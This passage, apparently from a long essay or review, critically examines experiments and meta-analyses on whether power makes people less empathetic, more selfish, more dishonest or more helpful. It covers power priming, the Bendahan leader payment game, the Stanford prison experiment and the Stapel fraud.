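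Pain is a better test of empathy than a rubber ball because it involves someone suffering. In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) had students write one of the two power essays, then showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical response in the fraction of a second after each picture appeared. Earlier research had linked the first parts of this response to an automatic emotional reaction and a later part to deliberate evaluation.

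If power blunts empathy for pain, responses to painful and harmless pictures should differ less in the high-power group. The difference wasn't significantly smaller at any stage. Both groups responded differently to the two kinds of picture, and they rated the pain about equally, at 5.94 with high power and 5.60 with low power on a nine-point scale. Ma and colleagues found a slightly stronger early response to all pictures in the high-power group, which might indicate closer attention, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance and did not depend on whether the pictures showed pain.

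This null result is much weaker evidence than the one from Many Labs 3. The analysis covered only 38 students, 19 in each group, so the true difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the study was probably too small and that they alternated participants between the conditions instead of assigning them at random. They also mention an earlier experiment in which the same kind of power priming did change brain responses to emotional voices. No one seems to have repeated the work on pain with a larger sample, so moderate effects in either direction remain possible.

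### Empathy and attitudes to violence

The largest effect on empathy in any of these experiments comes from *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (Guo and Yun, 2026), which analysed results from 146 Chinese students. The students wrote the usual essays recalling power or powerlessness, then rated how they felt at that moment, including how sensitive they were to others' emotions. Those who had recalled power averaged 4.14 on the seven-point empathy scale, compared with 5.33 for those who had recalled powerlessness. The effect size was d = 1.45, which means that about 93 percent of the low-power group would score above the high-power group's average.

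The students then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. Someone who dislikes violence should be faster when words like "robbery" share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. The high-power group showed a weaker association between violence and unpleasantness (d = 1.21). That association was still strong, however, so these students hadn't come to like violence. Lower empathy statistically accounted for roughly two-fifths of the difference between the groups. But only the essays were randomly assigned, so another effect of the essay could have lowered both empathy and the association.

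The effects on empathy are suspiciously large. They are more than twice the essays' effect on how powerful students felt (d = 0.55), which would be unusual if recalling power reduces empathy by making people feel powerful. Perhaps remembering being at someone's mercy makes people more tender or vulnerable, mostly for reasons other than feeling less powerful. Guo and Yun had no neutral group, so they can't tell whether power lowered empathy or powerlessness raised it. Students who had just written about controlling somebody, then answered questions about their sense of power and their sensitivity, might also have guessed what the study was about.

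In a second experiment, 178 students searched a grid for hidden words. Most of the words related to power for one group and to helplessness for the other. The effect on the sorting test was in the same direction but much smaller (d = 0.41). Before the search, the students had rated how much concern they usually feel for others. The priming had a detectable effect only on those with low or moderate concern. This fits the view that power amplifies character better than the view that it corrupts everyone, though the experiment did not test people with real power. It also did not measure momentary empathy, so the very large effect on it in the first experiment has no replication, even within the paper.

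### Experiments in which power improved accuracy

Other researchers have found that power makes people better at reading others. In four studies published in 2009 as *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall put people in high- and low-power roles, exposed them to words about power, or had them remember a time when they felt powerful or powerless. The high-power participants judged other people more accurately than the low-power ones, seemingly in part because they felt respected and proud. People who adopted a caring leadership style also did better than those who adopted a selfish one.

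One of these studies used much the same kind of recollection as the 2006 experiments but reached the opposite conclusion about its effect on accuracy. The type of memory might matter, because a student who remembers captaining a happy team may feel respected, while one who remembers bullying a younger brother may not. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that being respected and being in control may affect empathy differently. If so, some of the benefit comes from status, and a ruler whom people obey but don't respect might get none of it.

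Côté, Kraus and colleagues (2011) offered a way to reconcile the results in *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy*. They argued that power makes people pursue the aims they already have, so it should help a caring person read others' emotions but do little for an uncaring one. In one of their three studies, encouraging participants to care about others made them more accurate about a stranger's emotions only if they had also been led to feel powerful. In another, more caring employees did better on a test of reading emotions, and the link was stronger among those in senior positions.

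In 2016, Uskul, Paulmann and Weick found the opposite: people with high power were worse at recognising emotions in voices than people with low power. Pooling such studies gives only a weak average relationship. This could be because power improves accuracy in some people and reduces it in others, or because power hardly matters and the results of small studies vary by chance in both directions. Nobody seems to have directly replicated any of the three papers, so it is too early to choose between these explanations.

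### The weaknesses of power priming

Most of these experiments rely on the recall task, and it isn't clear that this task makes people feel especially powerful. In Guo and Yun's first experiment, the high-power group rated its sense of power at an average of 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint, and the low-power group averaged 3.62. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the averages were 4.74 and 4.03. In both experiments, students in the high-power group felt roughly neutral and only slightly more powerful than those in the low-power group.

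Ma and colleagues also asked two people who didn't know the conditions to rate how much power the essays expressed. The ratings differed greatly between conditions, averaging 5.7 and 2.8, but had almost no correlation with how powerful the writers felt (r = 0.08). A student can evidently describe an episode of great power without feeling powerful while writing about it.

Power priming has also produced weak results outside empathy research. Burgmer and Englich (2012) reported that making people feel powerful improved their performance at golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested this claim on 603 people in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* and found little or no effect on motor skill (d = 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22). They still did not find a strong effect when they excluded participants who had barely responded to the priming.

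The essay may change how a student feels, but it doesn't change their situation. Afterward, they have no more money or freedom than before, depend on the same people and fear the same examiners. According to most theories of power, changes in these circumstances are what change powerful people. Dependence theories require a reduced need for other people, which the essay doesn't produce. Kipnis blamed the repeated use of threats and rewards, which takes much longer than a ten-minute writing task. The failed replication in Many Labs 3 is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a brief feeling of power impairs perspective-taking, but very weak evidence against Kipnis's theory. For the same reason, anyone who dismisses the failed replications because an essay isn't real power can't use the original experiments as evidence about presidents.

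Participants may also guess what a study is about and behave as they think the researcher expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. Asking people to write about having power over somebody gives them a fairly strong hint. Ma and colleagues questioned their participants afterwards and concluded that none had seen the connection, though people may not mention a suspicion or even be aware of it. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem. Khademi's online study of 1,632 people compared priming with giving participants control over resources, and measured how much risk they took. According to *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, the page that accompanies the data, power slightly increased risk-taking on a measure with no consequences but had no significant effect on either of two measures with real consequences.

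The same warning applies to studies of empathy, even though it comes from research on risk-taking. Participants lose nothing by giving a lower rating for sensitivity to others' emotions, and Guo and Yun found their largest effect on this kind of measure. The letter E task and the expression test are less vulnerable to this problem because it is harder for participants to guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

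Many studies compare people who recalled having power with people who recalled lacking it, with no neutral group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, examined 399 studies of power and found that 64 percent had this design. Without a neutral group, researchers can't tell whether high or low power caused a difference, but they credited it to high power in more than half of the cases that Schaerer and colleagues could check. Only three of the 399 studies compared low power alone with a neutral condition, while 71 compared high power alone with one.

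The invented scale of care for others, with its average of 50, shows how much this can hide:

| What the essays did | High-power group | Neutral group | Low-power group | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling power lowered concern | 45 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Recalling powerlessness raised concern | 50 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Both essays lowered concern | 45 | 50 | 45 | 0 |

Without the neutral group, the first two rows look identical, though power is harmful only in the first. In the third row, power does as much harm as in the first, but a study without a neutral group would find no difference between high and low power. This third pattern is plausible. Schaerer and colleagues ran two experiments that included equal-power relationships for comparison, and found that people with high and low power treated others as tools to the same extent. They argue that any unequal relationship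 makes people think about what they can get out of each other.

Many Labs 3 had no neutral group either, so it can't rule out the third row for the restaurant message. Among the experiments in this section, the 2006 test with pictures of facial expressions and the brain-stimulation study did include one. Khademi and colleagues advise researchers to avoid priming that participants can see through and to measure choices with real consequences. Their own study gave some participants actual control over resources, which shows that researchers can do this even online with more than a thousand people.

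## Laboratory experiments on cheating, selfishness and helping

Some experiments avoid the weaknesses of power priming by giving participants real control over others. They also measure how participants use that control, not just what they notice or feel.

### Managers with and without formal powers

David Kipnis ran an early experiment on power in 1972. As MacLellan describes it, 28 business students managed workers from a distance on a simulated task. Half had formal powers, such as raising or cutting a worker's pay or transferring the worker, and the other half could only persuade. Those with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in 32 of those attempts (16 percent).

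The managers without formal powers always used persuasion, but they had no other option, and offering a raise isn't corrupt. The managers' opinions of their workers are more revealing. Those with formal powers rated their workers lower, and those without were almost three times as likely to think that the workers made an effort of their own accord. Kipnis also asked the managers whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke. Of those without formal powers, 79 percent were interested, compared with 35 percent of those with them. Each group had 14 managers, so that is about 11 against 5, and the gap would have disappeared if three managers in each group had answered differently.

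Managers with formal powers who made more attempts to influence their workers also thought less of them. This fits Kipnis's theory that using power leads to contempt, though managers may also send more orders to workers they already think are useless.

MacLellan repeated the experiment with seven students and concluded that managers had become reluctant to use their powers, because only two of 28 messages used them. But that count included only threats of punishment. All four students with formal powers offered their workers a raise, which is also a use of power, so the contrast with 1972 is much weaker than it looks. Three of the seven also openly doubted that the workers, who were in fact fictitious, existed.

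### Leaders who could pay themselves more

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which randomly chosen students decided how much money they and their followers would take home. The first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 points, in which case the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points, and the follower then lost 180. Taking extra points always made the group poorer, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

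Bendahan and colleagues varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and either three options or four. The estimated chance of a selfish choice doubled from the weakest leaders to the most powerful:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. All leaders then spent five rounds with one follower and three options. After that, 72 of them gained two more followers, and five rounds later they also gained the fourth, most selfish option. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and three options throughout.

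Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Among the leaders who said this, 81 percent of those who gained power chose selfishly at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 percent of those whose power stayed the same. About 52 percent of those who gained power did so at least half the time, compared with about 20 percent of the others. The stakes were fairly high for a student experiment, as leaders earned $59 on average and one earned $98.

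The leaders who gained power also became more selfish over time. Their estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent when they got more followers, and then to 39 percent when they got the fourth option. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent.

This is good evidence that giving people more power of this kind makes them behave more selfishly, but weaker evidence that power changed what they cared about, because the options available to them changed too. In the second experiment, a leader with one follower who took the extra 50 points left that follower with only 10. With three followers, the leader could take the same 50 points and leave each of them with 50, which looks much less harsh. The fourth option then tripled the reward for selfishness, and someone whose values stayed the same might take 150 extra points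 but not 50. Most of the increase in selfishness came with the fourth option, while the earlier rise after leaders gained followers was small enough that it could have been chance (p = 0.06).

The experiment also doesn't show that people gradually become more selfish the longer they hold the same amount of power. The leaders with one follower and three options were about as selfish in the last five rounds as in the first five. But the experiment lasted only 15 rounds in a computer laboratory, so this result may not apply to people who hold power for years.

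### Honesty and testosterone

Several weeks before the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave participants a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. More honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start. But honesty did not detectably reduce the effect of gaining power, so the researchers concluded that it had not protected leaders from corruption. If more and less honest leaders become more selfish at the same rate, however, the more honest ones are still less selfish at the end. With a sample of 168 leaders, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest protective effect.

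The researchers also measured testosterone in the participants' saliva. Gaining power increased selfishness at all the testosterone levels they compared, but the effect was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone (a coefficient of 1.91, compared with 0.81 among those with low testosterone). The researchers controlled for sex because the men had on average more than five times as much testosterone as the women. However, they did not change anyone's testosterone, so another factor correlated with it might explain the result.

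Mead (2018) proposed that narcissism, especially feeling entitled and exploiting others, links power to corruption. On this view, power should make people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and Tobore cites evidence that it does. That would be closer to a change of character than anything in the payment game, because a person who feels entitled to more will probably feel that way in other settings too.

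### The Stanford prison experiment and the mistreatment of others

People often cite the Stanford prison experiment of 1971 as evidence that power can lead to cruelty, which goes well beyond taking money from an anonymous student. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a university basement. Guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, kept them from using the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned for the experiment to last two weeks but stopped it after six days.

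Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, examined the experiment's archives, interviewed 15 participants and questioned the study's scientific merit. People usually take the experiment to show that ordinary people turn cruel when they get power, but the experimenters coached the guards. Prison Legal News quotes a recording in which David Jaffe, who played the prison warden, pressed a reluctant guard to be more active because "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'". The Psychologist's *Time to change the story* suggests that the experimenters in effect treated the guards as research assistants.

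The guards did mistreat prisoners, and the coaching doesn't excuse them. But nobody can tell how they would have behaved if they had been given power without coaching. Their behaviour may show more about how people act when an authority tells them that harshness serves a worthy purpose than about the effects of power itself. That is a reason for a ruler to worry about the people who carry out his orders, but it is little evidence of how ruling affects him.

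Later work suggests that power can be more dangerous in people whom others don't respect. A 2011 Kellogg School article describes a study in which people whose roles gave them power but little status tended to demean others. The article suggests that this may be why government clerks are sometimes rude. If so, a ruler whom everyone admires may have less reason to humiliate people than a prison guard has, but one who knows that people despise him may have more.

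Foulk describes an experiment that compared employees in their usual workplaces on days when researchers made them feel powerful and on ordinary days. On the powerful days, employees reported behaving more abusively towards co-workers. Because the experiment compared each person with themselves, differences in character between the powerful and the powerless can't explain the result. But the employees also reported that others were ruder to them on those days. They may have been more easily offended and snapped back, or they may have judged everybody's behaviour more harshly, including their own.

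### Hypocrisy and the Stapel fraud

The best-known claim about power and moral judgment is that powerful people are stricter with others and easier on themselves. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported five experiments supporting it. In the first, 61 Dutch students wrote about having or lacking power. Half then judged whether it was acceptable to overstate travel expenses. The rest rolled dice in a private cubicle to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, and reported the number themselves. Students who had recalled power judged overstating expenses somewhat more harshly (p = 0.08) but claimed more tickets (p = 0.04).

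Some students judged and others rolled the dice, so the experiment didn't show that any individual was a hypocrite. Each combination of essay and task had only about 15 students.

The next three experiments, with 172 students in total, compared judgments of one's own conduct with judgments of other people's. The students judged speeding to an appointment, leaving extra wages off a tax return, or keeping an abandoned bike that was probably stolen. Those with high power were more lenient towards themselves than towards others. Those with low power were not, and in two of the experiments they were harder on themselves. Only the first of the five experiments measured what students did rather than what they considered acceptable.

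In the final experiment, students who recalled power they felt entitled to were again easier on themselves. The pattern reversed among students who recalled power they felt they didn't deserve. This could matter for rulers, because few probably believe they have no right to rule, even if they took power in a coup.

Diederik Stapel, the paper's second author, turned out to be one of the most prolific frauds in psychology. Levelt, who chaired the investigation, reported fraud in 55 of Stapel's 137 publications and serious evidence of it in another 10. Callaway explained in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011) that Stapel often planned an experiment with a colleague, offered to collect the data, and returned weeks later with a file of invented data. The investigators concluded that his co-authors hadn't known about the fraud.

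Lammers told Callaway that he had worked independently of Stapel and collected all the data for his doctorate himself, and the investigators noted in their first report that his dissertation was not under suspicion. He reportedly also said that they had cleared the hypocrisy paper, which seems not to have been retracted. It would therefore be unfair to treat the paper as fraudulent. But even if all the data are genuine, the samples were small, the experiments relied mostly on brief priming, and several results were close to the usual threshold for significance. The paper should carry little weight until an independent team repeats the work with many more people.

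### When power leads people to give

Powerful people may simply be more ready to act, whether the action is good or bad. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee tested this idea in *From Power to Action* (2003). In their first experiment, participants faced a difficult blackjack hand. Taking another card would improve their odds but risk an immediate loss. Twelve of the 13 people who were about to manage a group task took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 who were about to be subordinates.

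Their third experiment applied the idea to a shared fund. Participants could act by taking from the fund in one version and by giving to it in the other. Recalling having power increased both taking and giving, compared with recalling lacking it or writing about neither. With only one version, the experiment would have seemed to show that power makes people greedy or that it makes them generous, depending on the version used.

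In the payment game, too, power may have made leaders more active rather than more selfish. Leaders had a default option, and both the generous and selfish options meant departing from it. If power only made people more active, it should have increased both generosity and selfishness. Bendahan and colleagues grouped generous choices with the default in their main tests, so those tests can't separate the two explanations.

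Other experiments suggest that whether power makes behaviour better or worse depends on the person. A study by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), for example, supports the view that power amplifies character. According to MacLellan, students with power divided a set of tasks between themselves and people who weren't there. Those who focused on others' needs took on more of the work, and those who kept track of favours left more of it for the others. The absent people couldn't complain or return a favour, so the first group's choice looks like real consideration.

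According to Bendahan and colleagues' summary, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest when they had power. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. A later experiment suggests that "weak" may only mean weaker than other participants. Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015), in *Out of Control!?*, measured moral identity in 84 Belgian students a day before asking them to write the usual essays about power. Some students then did a task meant to exhaust their self-control, and all of them had a chance to help somebody in need. The exhausting task reduced helping mainly among students who had recalled having power and had a weaker moral identity. But the average moral identity score was 6.18 out of 7, and a student one standard deviation below average still scored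 5.58, so students with a weaker moral identity still said that kindness and fairness mattered a good deal to them.

Joosten and colleagues found a similar pattern among employees, using co-workers' ratings of how helpful they were. The laboratory task relies on the idea that self-control runs out, which psychologists have since come to doubt. The employee data may therefore be better evidence, although the employees' power was not randomly assigned.

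These results are hard to reconcile fully with the payment game, in which honest leaders also got worse. Honesty and concern for others may be different enough to explain the discrepancy. An honest leader might feel no conflict about taking 150 points, since the rules allowed it and he deceived nobody, while a compassionate one would think about the three people left with almost nothing. If so, the most useful thing to know about a future ruler is whether he cares about people, and a reputation for honesty is a poor substitute for knowing that.

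Researchers also disagree on whether power or status leads people to treat others better. The Drucker Institute's *Power Play* describes a study by Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen in which people who felt powerful often treated others unfairly, while those who felt they had high status behaved much better. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, but it looked only at kinds of help that could not improve the helper's own status. Both could be right if respected people are fair partly because they want to keep other people's respect. They might then be no more helpful than anyone else when helping cannot affect how others see them. Powerful people might depend less on such rewards, so those who want to help would do so anyway.

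### Separating who applies from what the role does

Bendahan and colleagues ruled out selection effects by choosing leaders at random. Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions*, measured both selection effects and changes in behaviour. Students at a German university first rolled a computerised die and reported the result, which determined their own pay. They could earn up to 12 euros more by lying, or 15 if they rolled a six, which paid nothing. They then did the same for a team of three, where the leader's report would determine what each member earned.

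In one version, 144 students could apply to be the leader. In the other, with 118 students, the computer chose leaders at random. Everyone, including students who hadn't applied, had to say what they would report if they became the leader. So if lying increased from the first task to the second, it was not because dishonest people had become leaders.

| Group | Lied for themselves | Lied for the team |
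|---|---|---|
| Women who could apply | 5% | 24% |
| Men who could apply | 26% | 32% |
| Women, random leaders | 12% | 18% |
| Men, random leaders | 36% | 46% |

Of the 18 men who had lied for their own benefit, 17 applied to lead, compared with 38 of the 51 honest men, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Honest and dishonest women applied at similar rates, but only four women had lied.

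Of the students who could apply, men and women combined, 15 percent had already lied for themselves. Among those who did apply, the figure was 19 percent, so selection would have added only about 4 percentage points. When the same students were deciding for a team, 28 percent lied, 13 points more than the original 15 percent. The role therefore changed behaviour more than selection did in this game. But applying was easy and free, and three-quarters of the students did it. A contest for high office lasts for decades and eliminates nearly everyone, so selection could have a much larger effect there.

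It is also unclear whether the change was corruption, because a leader who lied also earned more for two other people, and the extra money came only from the researchers' budget. In an online follow-up, women tended to lie as leaders when they believed that most of their team would have lied too, so they may have been trying to do what the team wanted. Such a leader is more like a mayor who exaggerates flood damage to get her town a bigger grant than one who steals the grant.

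When the computer chose leaders at random, lying rose less, from about 25 percent to 32 percent overall, and the rise was not significant for either sex. Grosch and colleagues infer that women became more dishonest because they had the chance to apply for the role. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another don't prove that the groups differ. The researchers also acknowledge that the study was too small to detect modest changes. In the follow-up, women who applied were about as likely to switch from honesty to lying as women who didn't apply (36 and 32 percent).

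### Accountability and visibility

None of these experiments compared leaders who had to answer for their choices with leaders who didn't, so the evidence on accountability is indirect. In the payment game, followers sat in the same room as their leader but never learned who the leader was, and they could not object or retaliate. Leaders knew what the group considered responsible because they had just heard the result of the poll. Most of them broke the rule anyway, which suggests that knowing a rule restrains leaders much less than having somebody enforce it.

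Who can see the cheating also matters. In Lammers and colleagues' first experiment, students rolled real dice in private, so no one could prove that a particular student had cheated. Grosch and colleagues recorded every roll and expected less lying as a result. Yet nearly half the men in the random version lied for their teams. The researchers could see these lies, but they didn't know the students' names and did nothing in response. The teammates, who might have cared, saw only the number that the leader reported.

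Anicich (2016), in *The Psychological Experience of Middle-Power in Social Hierarchies*, found that people in the middle of a hierarchy behaved more ethically than people at the top or the bottom. Most studies can't detect this pattern, since just 30 of the 557 that Anicich reviewed reported anything about the middle. Having a boss might explain why people in the middle behave better than those at the top, but people at the bottom have bosses too, so something else must also be involved, perhaps resentment or need among those with the least.

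Tobore argues that powerful people's sense of superiority grows where nobody oversees them, citing employers who abuse foreign maids. A maid whose legal papers depend on her employer can't easily leave or complain, and no one else sees what happens in the house. Tobore thinks almost any employer could become abusive in such a setting. His cases can't establish that, because nobody counts the employers in the same position who treat their maids well.

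Researchers could extend the payment game by taking away the extra followers and the fourth option after the fifteenth round, then having the leaders play five more rounds to see whether the added selfishness outlasted the power. They could also let followers in half the groups learn their leader's name and vote to replace the leader, which would show how much of the selfishness depended on leaders being anonymous and safe from removal.

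## What the meta-analyses find

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Averaging cancels much of the chance error but not faults that most of the studies share. For example, if participants tend to guess what an experiment is about, their guesses will affect the average too.

Several of the meta-analyses on power combine correlations. A correlation (r) measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that they don't. A positive correlation between power and cheating means that more powerful people tend to cheat more, whether because power changed them or because cheats gain power.

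### Harmful conduct

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, combined 132 samples from 95 articles. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour, and status with less. Part of each association was indirect, through how people think about moral questions, and this indirect part was stronger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power.

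Being respected may make people less likely to cheat, but people also lose respect when others catch them cheating. That would produce a negative correlation between status and cheating even if status had no effect on behavior.

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 effects from 154 papers. Eighty of these effects, from nearly 18,000 people, concerned harmful ways of pursuing rewards, such as lying, aggression, corruption and abusive supervision. Power's average correlation with these behaviors was 0.192, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.254. These figures are corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which make correlations look weaker than they are.

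To see how large that is, imagine two groups of equal size, one powerful and one not. The correlation converts to an effect size like this:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.384 / 0.981 ≈ 0.39

If harmful conduct follows a bell curve among both powerful and powerless people, the two curves overlap by about 84 percent. About 58 percent of powerful people would behave worse than the midpoint between the two groups' averages, compared with 42 percent of powerless people. An employer who knew only that an applicant had held power would therefore learn very little about how that applicant behaves.

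The uncorrected correlation in Wei and Jiao's table is lower, at 0.113, which would mean an overlap of about 91 percent. This may be a misprint, because they give 0.180 for harmless ways of pursuing rewards and 0.171 for harmless and harmful ways together. The correlation for harmful ways would have to be nearer 0.16 to produce that average.

The results also vary across studies by much more than chance would explain. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between −0.171 and 0.509. If these correlations follow a bell curve, power is associated with less harmful conduct in about a quarter of the settings studied. The category of harmful conduct is also broad. It includes people competing with their colleagues and companies investing too much or buying too many other firms. A chief executive who overpays for a rival doesn't necessarily care less about other people.

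This estimate mixes experiments with surveys, so it can't separate a selection effect from an effect of holding power. The payment game in which Bendahan and colleagues chose leaders at random is better evidence for separating the two, but it is only one study.

Wei and Jiao checked for publication bias mainly by looking at whether the results spread evenly around the average and by calculating a "fail-safe number", the number of unseen studies with no effect needed to make the average non-significant. Their threshold for this number was five times the number of effects, plus ten. For harmful conduct the threshold was 410, and the fail-safe number was 6,971. Wei and Jiao concluded that publication bias was not serious, and they adjusted the estimates that failed the test. But a high fail-safe number only suggests that the average isn't zero. If journals had rejected half of the disappointing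 studies, the true correlation could be well below 0.19 and the fail-safe number could still exceed the threshold.

### Helping

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled only experiments, in which researchers briefly gave people power or a feeling of power and then measured whether they helped, gave or cooperated. The 48 papers contained 106 effects and 14,871 participants. On average, power had no significant effect on helping. The high-power group helped 0.08 standard deviations less, both when researchers observed people's behavior and when they asked people about it, and the intervals ran from about −0.3 to 0.15. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still exist.

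The method of giving people power made no detectable difference either. The average effect was −0.10 when participants were put in a powerful role and −0.03 when they recalled an experience of power. Critics of power priming might have expected roles to have a much larger effect than recall, although a role in an experiment also ends within the hour, and most participants know that it will.

Two features of the situation did seem to matter:

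| Kind of helping | Number of effects | High power compared with low power | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others could see it | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| The appeal mentioned benefits to the helper | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| The appeal mentioned only benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

On these figures, powerful people help more when it makes them look good or gets them something in return, and possibly less when nobody is watching. A ruler might, for example, build a children's hospital with his name on it but ignore a prison that no journalist can visit. If he no longer needed to impress anyone, he might help less.

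The table rests on less evidence than it appears to. Zhu and colleagues' list of studies seems to include two experiments twice, once from an unpublished thesis and once from a published article, because the group sizes and the proportions of women match exactly. These entries account for four of the ten effects for visible helping, including the three largest. The other six still average about 0.6, but five of them also involved an appeal to self-interest, so it is hard to tell whether powerful people helped because others could see them or because they expected to benefit.

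More than twenty of the listed effects lie outside their own confidence intervals, mostly because the effect has a minus sign and the interval doesn't. The minus signs are probably correct, since researchers often print only the size of a difference and give its direction in the text. But if they were wrong, the overall average would move by about 0.2 towards more helping and the drop in unseen helping would disappear, so that result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

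Publication bias is less of a worry here. A third of the effects came from unpublished work, and Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between published studies (−0.03) and unpublished ones (−0.16). Comparing the two is a more direct test than a fail-safe number because it uses results that journals hadn't selected.

Wei and Jiao's corrected correlation between power and helping, giving, trusting and similar conduct is also close to zero, at −0.074 (interval −0.152 to 0.004). The result failed their fail-safe test, scoring 139 when 215 was required. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, power is associated with more of this conduct in nearly two-fifths of settings.

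An average near zero could mean that power does nothing, or that it makes some people kinder and others meaner by about the same amount. Joosten and colleagues' experiment with Belgian students shows how an average can hide differences between people. Exhausted students with power helped less mainly if being moral was less important to how they saw themselves. Zhu and colleagues list the experiment only as an average difference of almost exactly zero.

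### Emotion and amplified character

Sabey and colleagues tested approach-inhibition theory as a whole, using 1,712 effects from 813 samples and 269,534 people. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was more strongly linked to pursuing rewards than to ignoring threats. Power was also linked to behaviour through attention, thinking and, mostly, emotion.

*Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, reports that people with power felt more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it felt more fear and distress. The gratitude is a little surprising if, as Kipnis thought, powerful people come to despise their subordinates. But they could be grateful for their luck rather than to their staff.

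If power acts mainly through emotion, its effects may be less permanent than a change of values would be. A new minister may be elated for six months and then get used to the job, and a dictator who expects a coup may never feel elated. But cheerful people may also find it easier to gain influence, or to believe they have it, so a link between power and good mood doesn't show that power came first.

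Sabey and colleagues found support for the theory, including its claim that power makes people think more automatically, which Yin and Smith disputed. Pooling more studies doesn't settle this dispute, because if the original researchers measured automatic thinking badly, averaging their results doesn't correct the error.

Power was linked to helping people and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey concludes that "power is like caffeine" and strengthens whatever was already there. The results are compatible with this view, that power amplifies character, but also with power making everybody more active, as in the experiment in which recalling power increased both taking from a shared fund and giving to it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure people's kindness before they get power and then see whether kind people become kinder and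 unkind people less kind. The links with helping and with aggression don't show this by themselves, because the same people could be doing more of both.

### Holding a position and feeling powerful

Wei and Jiao separated objective power, such as a senior post or a chief executive's formal authority, from felt power. People with more objective power tended to feel more powerful, but the corrected correlation was only 0.42, so many people must feel more or less powerful than their position suggests.

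Felt power was the better predictor of behaviour. Its correlation with pursuing rewards, by harmless and harmful means combined, was 0.233, compared with 0.093 for objective power. Part of this gap may exist because felt power is self-rated, unlike objective measures such as job title. An employee who rates her own influence and initiative on the same form may rate both highly because she is in a good mood or thinks well of herself.

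The two kinds of power also seemed to push in opposite directions on what Wei and Jiao call inhibition, which covers staying silent and giving way to others but also helping and giving. They split the link between objective power and inhibition into two parts:

0.166 (direct) − 0.089 (through feeling powerful) = 0.077 (total)

A higher post is linked to inhibition in two ways. Directly, if two officials feel equally powerful, the one in the higher post would tend to show more inhibition. Indirectly, a higher post usually makes people feel more powerful, and people who feel powerful show less inhibition. Overall, people in higher posts showed very slightly more inhibition.

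Wei and Jiao think the direct part reflects people who haven't noticed they have power, and so feel and act powerless. That seems implausible for a chief executive. High posts also bring duties and scrutiny, which could make people more careful, and a senior manager may spend much of the week helping others because it is her job. Only five studies measured objective power and inhibition together, and their fail-safe number was 15, below the required 35. The category also combines generosity with timidity, so it is unclear which increased.

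If the pattern is real, the restraint comes from something about the post. A ruler who abolished the courts and the press would escape their scrutiny while keeping his power, so evidence from executives who answer to a board might understate the danger he poses.

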